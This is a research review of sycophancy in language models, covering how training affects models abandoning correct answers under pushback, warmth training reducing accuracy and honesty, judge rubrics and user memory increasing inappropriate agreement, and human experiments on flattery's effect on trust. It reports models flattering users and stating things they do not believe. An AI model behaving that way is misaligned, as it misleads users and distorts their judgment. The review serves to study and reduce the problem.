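A user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the model by more than the original answer's lead. If the right answer leads by 1 on a log-odds scale and the suggestion shifts the model by 2 toward another answer, the model switches. If the lead is 5, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. A count of changed answers therefore depends on both how much a model defers and how firmly it held its original view, and can't separate the two.

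Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. As a result, the released models switched answers less often than the pretrained ones when a user's suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences at least as much. Sycophancy is usually measured by counting these switches, so the released models appeared less sycophantic. Larger leads also make it harder for users to talk a model out of its mistakes.

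The deference dates from pretraining, and post-training barely changed which wordings and speakers had more influence. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between wordings or speakers for each pair of a pretrained model and its released descendant, on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the same wording or speaker had more influence before and after post-training. Some of this influence is not deference to a person, however. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which does not endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

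The pattern was different in conversation. When the user objected without giving a reason or naming an alternative, the pretrained models that could be tested, except Qwen2.5, gave up at most about 20% of even their loosely held correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

When the user's reply named a wrong option, as in "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to it in 61–100% of cases. When the same sentence came before the question, they followed it in only 12–52%. For several models, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch. Every post-trained version of OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, so these models were complying with the disagreement rather than weighing it as evidence. Qwen2.5's released version gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

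This behavior is hard to explain as the amplification of a habit, because the pretrained models rarely showed it and it first appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Preference training then made the OLMo-2 models more likely to give in and the Tülu 3 models less likely to, which would be consistent with a reward that favored agreement in the first case and firmness in the second. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single reply from the user.

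### Studies that disagree

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that models' susceptibility to misleading cues comes largely from post-training, even when the cue is part of the prompt. They tested five model families with seven kinds of cue, including a suggested answer, irrelevant facts and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. In four families, the pretrained model switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as the post-trained model. Llama 3.1 switched 11 times before post-training and about 5,950 times after it.

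These are counts, so a pretrained model that got fewer questions right at first would have had fewer chances to switch. Even so, the results differ sharply from those of Yao and colleagues. Qwen2.5 was again the exception, with more switches before post-training than after. Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible reason that its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. If that data already contained assistants' habits, the model could have learned them before post-training, which would make the effects of the two stages harder to separate.

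The findings may conflict partly because the studies tested models of different sizes. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Like Yao and colleagues, they found that instruction tuning mainly widens the lead of the true answer. Small models could still be easier to sway after tuning, while large ones were usually harder to sway.

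In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that biased raters are responsible. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The model dropped a correct answer under pushback 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time afterward.

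A human preference for agreement cannot have caused this rise. In about half of the data, the "preferred" answer was the one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the "rejected" answer was the one from a far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. An AI judge helped select most of the rest. The preferred answers also agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

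Of the two models that wrote the answers, the large one gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. The assistant trained on their answers picked up this habit even though the answers showed no sign of it. When Blank and colleagues trained an assistant only on this part of the data, with the large model's answers labeled as preferred, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the figure fell to 0.6%. Across 15 assistants trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in predicted much of how often the assistant gave in.

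The theorem is consistent with this result because it applies to whatever reward training uses, wherever the tilt came from. But the result undermines the common practice of auditing labels for the tilt. An audit of the OLMo 3 labels would have found a healthy preference for correction. Blank and colleagues also tried to filter out the pairs responsible, but removing 60,000 pairs made no difference. They concluded that the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

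Even for OLMo 3, researchers disagree about which training stage increases sycophancy most. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning increased it by 8.0 points, DPO by 2.2, and the last stage, which uses rewards that a computer can verify, by 11.7. Blank and colleagues found almost no change in that last stage. The tests applied different kinds of pressure, and a model may learn to resist one kind while becoming more vulnerable to another.

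These studies rule out RLHF as the only source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. Their evidence about human raters is more limited, because the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or fixed pairs of models. The studies therefore can't show what happens when a company trains on its own users' ratings, and the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe could still occur there.

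### AI judges in place of people

If the problem starts with human raters, developers could replace them. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit raters' biases. Many developers already use an AI judge to score answers against a rubric, a short written description of a good answer. But a rubric can also reward agreement, even if nobody intended it to.

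Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values that most people would want in an assistant, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric favored answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared an opposite rubric for each value. The opposite rubric for supportiveness rewarded honest criticism and appropriate doubt.

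They then trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each on a different rubric. Each copy wrote eight answers to every prompt, and an AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. Training made the copy more likely to give answers that scored above the average of the eight. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested every copy on the same set of more than 3,000 messages, using the grader that separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement.

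Copies trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for copies trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. It also grew with training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, as expected if optimization was amplifying a bias in the judge's scores. It was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

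Part of the difference comes from the opposite rubrics, which explicitly reward correction. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases. The original rubrics raised that rate by about 2 percentage points, and the opposite rubrics lowered it by about 1. All the copies were quite sycophantic, and the choice of rubric changed this only slightly.

The researchers had also chosen values they expected to encourage sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values and had a model rate how likely each was to do so if a judge gave it too much weight. They narrowed the list to 200 and, for each value, asked which of two answers a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 scenarios. The final 20 came from values for which the predicted choice was the sycophantic answer at least 85% of the time. This is a sensible way to test whether a well-meant rubric can make a model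 more sycophantic, but it can't show how often ordinary rubrics do so, because the selection left out the values least likely to have that effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. An AI judge can thus push a model toward or away from flattery, depending on a few sentences that developers can read and rewrite before training.

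## Whether a warm personality makes a model less accurate

A rubric that rewards supportiveness can accidentally make an assistant more agreeable. Companies also deliberately train their models to be warm, assuming that a friendlier manner won't change the substance of their answers. Researchers at Oxford trained five models to answer more warmly and found that all of them made more mistakes. A second team has since disputed that warmth was the cause.

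### How companies train a character

Character training changes how a model talks, including how formal, direct or warm it is. The model remains an AI assistant, whereas in role-play it takes on the identity of a particular person or job (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). Developers can train a character with example answers, RLHF or feedback from other models, but the process is "largely undocumented", according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work.

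In a 2024 post about Claude's character, Anthropic outlined how it instills traits in the model. The company draws up a list of traits, has Claude write several answers to messages relevant to them, has Claude rank the answers by how well they fit the traits, and trains it on the rankings. Anthropic's staff choose and adjust the list, but no human scores the answers, so a rater's taste for flattery can't directly influence the training. Training for a trait such as warmth could still make the model more likely to agree with users if it has learned from human writing that warm people tend to agree.

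Anthropic has also studied how training changed the emotional tone of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to 171 emotion words, and compared them before and after post-training. Post-training had strengthened the patterns for "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened those for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". When a user called the model the wisest AI they had ever met, the pretrained version gave a flattered reply, while the finished version said the praise wasn't accurate. Post-training as a whole therefore seems to have reduced Claude's enthusiasm, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of character training.

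OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, after users complained that it felt too formal. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said it would add small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, a company can add a little warmth without making its model less honest. But OpenAI described the changes as subtle, and it didn't explain in the announcement what the tests measured.

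### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies. Four were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o.

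The researchers used an automatic measure called SocioT Warmth to check that the training had worked. It scores an answer as warm if GPT-2, a small older language model, estimates that the answer is more likely to follow phrases such as "My friend said" than phrases such as "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so they tested each model after its second pass. Human raters also judged the retrained models' answers to be warmer.

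The four tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo), and medicine (MedQA). The researchers rewrote the medical exam questions to be about the user's brother or daughter, so that they sounded like questions people really ask. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the models and types of message that fared worst.

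The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each question, for instance to voice an emotion, to express closeness to the model or to suggest a wrong answer. The gap between the warm models and the originals depended on what the user had added:

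| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

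Sycophancy explains only part of the drop in accuracy, however. In the analysis that included false beliefs, warm models' error rates were 6.8 percentage points higher even when the user stated no belief and showed no emotion. The gap rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so roughly four of those points come from giving in to the user. Some of the plain questions, such as the one about coughing, hint at a misconception, and a warm model may go along with it. But warm models also did worse on trivia questions, which usually contain nothing to agree with.

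### Ruling out other causes

Retraining a model on any new text can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was responsible.

The warm models mostly kept their general abilities, scoring about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only the smallest model, Llama 8B, did worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

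The most important check was to train three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. If retraining had caused the errors, the cold models should also have made more errors than the originals. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

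Prompting gave weaker evidence that warmth reduces accuracy. Instructing the same three models to be warm lowered accuracy in many cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B when the user stated a false belief. But the losses were generally smaller than after training and varied more between models and tests.

The cold models are an imperfect comparison, because a direct and concise style may improve accuracy. If retraining lowers accuracy and directness raises it, the two effects could cancel out, and the cold models would look undamaged. Ibrahim and colleagues also had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one to keep its training stable, so each training step changed the cold version less. A cleaner comparison would train a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged.

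### Warmth or the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the Oxford dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three small open models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites of those replies.

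Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 7.0 points with the original replies and by 5.7 with the warm ones. The losses were 7.0 and 6.7 points on TriviaQA, and 5.0 and 5.3 on MedQA. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models got worse because the training conversations differed too much from the test questions, and that warmth was not the root cause.

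This is a serious objection, but it applies more clearly to small models than to large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their smallest model lost general knowledge, and they ran the cold comparison only on models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, so training on the original replies could overwrite more of what the models already knew. Nobody has published the same comparison for a large model.

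The test formats also differed. In the Oxford study, warm models kept their scores on multiple-choice questions but did worse when they answered in their own words. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which may hide the effect they were looking for. Both studies required written answers on TriviaQA. On that test, warm training lowered the scores of the Llama and Qwen models by 4 points more than training on the original replies did, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 9 points less.

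The new study also provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Its sycophancy test made models choose between two answers, one of which matched the user's views. Models without warmth training already chose the matching answer at least 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

Shi and colleagues also criticized the warmth measure, SocioT Warmth. They had people rate how empathetic the answers in each pair were, and SocioT Warmth matched people's ratings of which answer was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. It therefore shouldn't be the only evidence that a model has become warmer. The Oxford study also had human ratings, though, so its models probably were warmer.

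A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is more informative about honesty. They collected 4,803 prompts resembling the test questions and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the prompt: direct for mathematics and logic, professional for medicine, firm where the user needed correcting, and warm for emotional support.

Uniform warmth did almost no harm to factual accuracy. Scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points in any of the three models. But the models had been trained on similar questions, which may have offset some of the harm.

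Training a model to be uniformly warm can make it less likely to state what it knows, even if it keeps that knowledge. The MASK test measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Researchers first find out what a model treats as true, then give it a reason to state something else. Training on uniformly warm answers lowered the honesty score from 50% to 27% for the Llama model, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. The models trained on varied tones scored 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. The test had only 125 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but the uniformly warm model was the least honest in all three families.

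In the earlier experiment with ChatGPT's replies, however, the warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original replies. The models trained on varied tones again did best. Shi and colleagues also trained one small model by reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. It became more empathetic but less honest, and it recalled fewer facts. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single run on one model.

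### The agreement inside warm text

Part of the dispute comes from what "warm" meant in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues had the replies rewritten with more expressions of empathy, words such as "we" and "us", informal language, and validation. Only validation comes close to agreement. The instruction to preserve the facts should have prevented outright false agreement, and the researchers compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. But a rewrite can pass that check and still open with praise that wasn't in the original.

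A model may also pick up a tendency to agree with users from training text that looks neutral, as happened with the preference data that Blank and colleagues studied. GPT-4o wrote the warm replies in the Oxford study, so the models trained on them might have inherited some of its habits. But GPT-4o also wrote the training replies for the cold models, and their results are evidence against this explanation.

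Studies of role-play have the same problem of definition. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 small open models played characters who varied in agreeableness, a personality trait that covers both kindness and a dislike of conflict. In nine models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation was 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B, but −0.48 for GPT-OSS 20B. A positive link is unsurprising, since agreeable people are by definition inclined to go along with others. The exceptions suggest that a model can learn to portray a kind character who doesn't give in.

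### Separating the two inside a model

Researchers can test the link more directly by steering, which means adding a pattern of activity to a model while it writes. To find the pattern for warmth, they record the model's activity on warm text and on text that isn't warm, and take the difference between the averages. The result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy are at an angle θ to each other, moving a distance α along one also moves the model by

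$$\alpha \cos\theta$$

along the other. At right angles cos θ is 0, and developers could adjust each trait without touching the other. If cos θ is 0.6, every step away from sycophancy is also 0.6 of a step away from warmth.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that the directions for sycophancy and warmth overlap in Llama 2 7B, a small, old model. They measured how often the model favored the sycophantic or the warm option on test questions.

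| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with the overlap removed | 51.5% | 42–43% |

When Ogasawara and colleagues reduced a model's sycophancy, it lost more than half of its warmth, and steering toward warmth at the same time hardly helped. They then changed the coordinates to give each trait its own axis, so they could change one without moving along the other. This recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy, but warmth stayed well below its starting level, so some of the connection remained after they had removed the geometric overlap. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

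Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. Steering it toward "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one case, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, and took the user's fear seriously. When steered toward "loving", the model told the user never to fear their gift. When steered away from "loving", it rejected the belief more bluntly than the unsteered model had.

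These results show that a single internal change can affect both kindness and honesty, but not that every model must trade one for the other, since the unsteered answer was honest and fairly kind. Steering pushes one pattern regardless of the situation, whereas training can adjust many patterns at once and vary the adjustment with the situation.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the view that training can do better. It describes models trained on empathetic text paired with personas low in agreeableness. They became warmer and safer than the original models, but scored modestly lower on MMLU. In three of the four models, this training left less overlap between the directions for warmth and compliance than ordinary warmth training did. The experiment measured safety, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether a warm model will correct a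 user's mistake.

Changing only the wording of the instructions can sometimes limit how much accuracy a model loses when it is made warmer. Shi and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for GPT-4o mini. Telling it to be warm in every reply reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the highest TriviaQA score of the eight. The effects were less predictable for Llama 3.1 8B, where the instruction to be warm raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved the score for medical reasoning. Even under the best instructions, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on the forced-choice test.

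### Profiles and memory

Many assistants also adapt to each user. They save details from earlier conversations and place a summary, or profile, before the next question. The model's weights stay the same, but the information about the user may change its answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. They scored the responses with the same grader they had used for preference data. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

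A profile of a different user changed the rate little, so the effect depended on the profile matching the message, not on the extra text alone. A long conversation about science, mathematics and programming lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Long conversations with a fictional user raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that user was not the person who wrote the message.

The profile had less effect when it was further from the message, adding 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when the science conversation, about 32,000 tokens long, came between them. The users' attitude made a larger difference than any profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

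In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 38 students at American colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask if they behaved badly. Reddit users had blamed the person asking in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

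With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a profile drawn from a student's conversations raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively. Adding the full conversations instead raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while the profiles had no significant effect. Neither significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate.

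Several differences between the studies could explain why Jain and colleagues found much larger increases in flattery than Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Jain's study used Reddit conflicts about the user's own conduct, where models are most likely to flatter, while Bhattacharjee's test set also included factual claims. Jain's study also told the model to personalize its answer when it gave the model a user's profile. The conflicts were unrelated to the students' real lives, so the profiles contained little relevant information, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information. If so, a company could keep the memory feature and reduce flattery by rewording the instruction.

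Neither study measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and messages designed to cause trouble, and Jain and colleagues studied a small group of students and ten conflicts. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the later experiments, sycophancy increased in most of the models tested, though some newer ones, such as GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, barely changed when they received a profile.

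## How flattery changes users' trust and judgment

An assistant's flattery does little harm to users who discount it, but discounting it requires them to judge an answer's content separately from how pleasant it is to read. People are bad at making this kind of separation when they judge one another. In 1920, the psychologist Thorndike named this problem the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences judgments of that person's particular qualities.

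### The warm lecturer and the cold one

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of two filmed interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. In the warm interview, he said he encouraged and enjoyed discussion. In the cold one, he said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

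The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. The warm version scored 5.48 for liking on an eight-point scale and the cold version 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, but very few of the second did.

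The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so his words had changed how he looked to the students who heard them.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked some students whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most wrongly said it had not, and many stuck to this under questioning. Other students were asked whether those ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version believed that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. Asking raters whether an assistant's charm has swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

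Liking an accent is a matter of taste, but people who rate an AI assistant are supposed to judge whether it is right. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to this task. Male students graded an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. In another study, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people who had heard in advance that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher. If people judge AI answers the way Landy and Sigall's students judged essays, a pleasing manner raises the ratings of bad answers more than those of good ones.

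### What "49% more" means

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in *Science* in March 2026, began by comparing 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often". That figure is a gap in percentage points, and the relative difference is much larger. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misread it as meaning that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to side with the user.

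In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, on about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed what the user had done or planned in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate there is zero by definition, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Stanford (2026) describes the 49% as covering both sets, and the two gaps do average 49 points when weighted by the number of prompts.

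The figures of 39% for people and 87% for models exclude answers that took no clear position, which most did not. Across all answers to the general requests, people affirmed the user about 12% of the time and the models about 25%. The models still affirmed users about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and one small model, Mistral 7B, affirmed users slightly less often than people did. The human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

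### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such answers affect people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterward.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In one, a husband shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and answered questions.

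The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, which was either friendly and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The second kept the neutral tone and varied the supposed author, so half of the participants believed a person had written the reply.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to regard the user's actions as justified and another to regard them as unjustified. They told both to be polite, respectful and empathic.

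The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with criticism, in points on 1-to-7 scales (0 to 7 for trust).

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
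| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, participants who discussed a real conflict with the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgment were up to three times as large in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people are harder to sway about events they lived through.

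Participants' messages to the other person showed the same influence. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. One likely reason is that approving replies rarely consider the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the approving chatbot did so in fewer than 10% of its replies.

Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, the participants seemed largely unaware of what had influenced them. Afterward, 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot volunteered that it was objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who wrote this about the critical one. When participants believed that an AI rather than a person had written the reply, they trusted the writer less and rated the answer lower, but the writer's approval influenced them just as much.

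### Agreement without warmth

The first experiment separated two of the qualities that make an assistant likable, a friendly tone and approval. Approval distorted participants' judgment, with a large effect on whether they felt in the right and whether they wanted to make amends. A friendly tone had no significant effect on either. This is good news for developers who want a warm assistant, since in this setting warm criticism worked about as well as cold criticism.

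Tone altered one result. Approval increased trust in the adviser's integrity by less when the reply was friendly. The estimated reduction was 0.57 points, nearly as large as the 0.61-point gain from approval. If neutral tone was the baseline in the regression, as the raw averages suggest, friendly approval added almost no trust in the adviser's integrity. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that reaches almost to zero, but it suggests that people grow suspicious when agreement is too charming.

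### What the experiments compared

The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described, so its criticism was not necessarily honest. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues deliberately sought out conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side. A chatbot that condemns everyone in such conflicts will be unfair to many of them, so users may have preferred the approving chatbot partly because they resented unfair criticism. This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, where the criticism at least matched what most Reddit users thought.

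A balanced chatbot would have made a better comparison, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had none, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that approval and condemnation have very different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from each.

They also measured intentions right after a single exchange. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, provides evidence on longer use. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave users emotional support and affirmation immediately, but over time it made dealing with other people feel like harder work.

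Flattery affects political views as well as private quarrels. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments, each with roughly a thousand people, in which participants discussed political issues with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot came away with more extreme views.

### When flattery costs trust

Other researchers have found that people trust a flatterer less. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They wrote down a guess, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

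Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with only 29 of the 50 given the agreeing version. Some of those who kept using the agreeing version did not trust it. Among 16 people who followed it throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, 15 said afterward that it was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

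Carro's chatbot was an extreme case. It agreed so blatantly that many participants thought its behavior was abnormal and blamed the instructions they had been given for using it. They may also have stopped using it because a chatbot that confirms any guess can't help answer factual questions, such as when Napoleon died. Scores on a standard trust questionnaire fell by a statistically significant amount only among participants who saw the correct answers after each question.

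Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and that was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity, meaning how sincere it seemed, rather than just eager to please.

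Users rated complimentary chatbots as less authentic when they adopted the user's opinion than when they stayed balanced (3.55 versus 4.03 on a seven-point scale). Neutral chatbots seemed more authentic when they agreed (4.09 versus 3.71). Users also placed more trust in chatbots that seemed authentic. Apparently, users saw agreement combined with praise as a sales technique, but saw agreement in a sober tone as an independent opinion. The interaction between tone and agreement is small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings, but it is in the same direction as the tone result in Cheng's first experiment, which used different topics and a different measure.

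Compliments also increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like a person, and agreement increased it by making people less irritated and defensive. Flattery therefore raised trust in some ways and lowered it in others. A chatbot that agrees with users without complimenting them gets most of the benefit without arousing suspicion.

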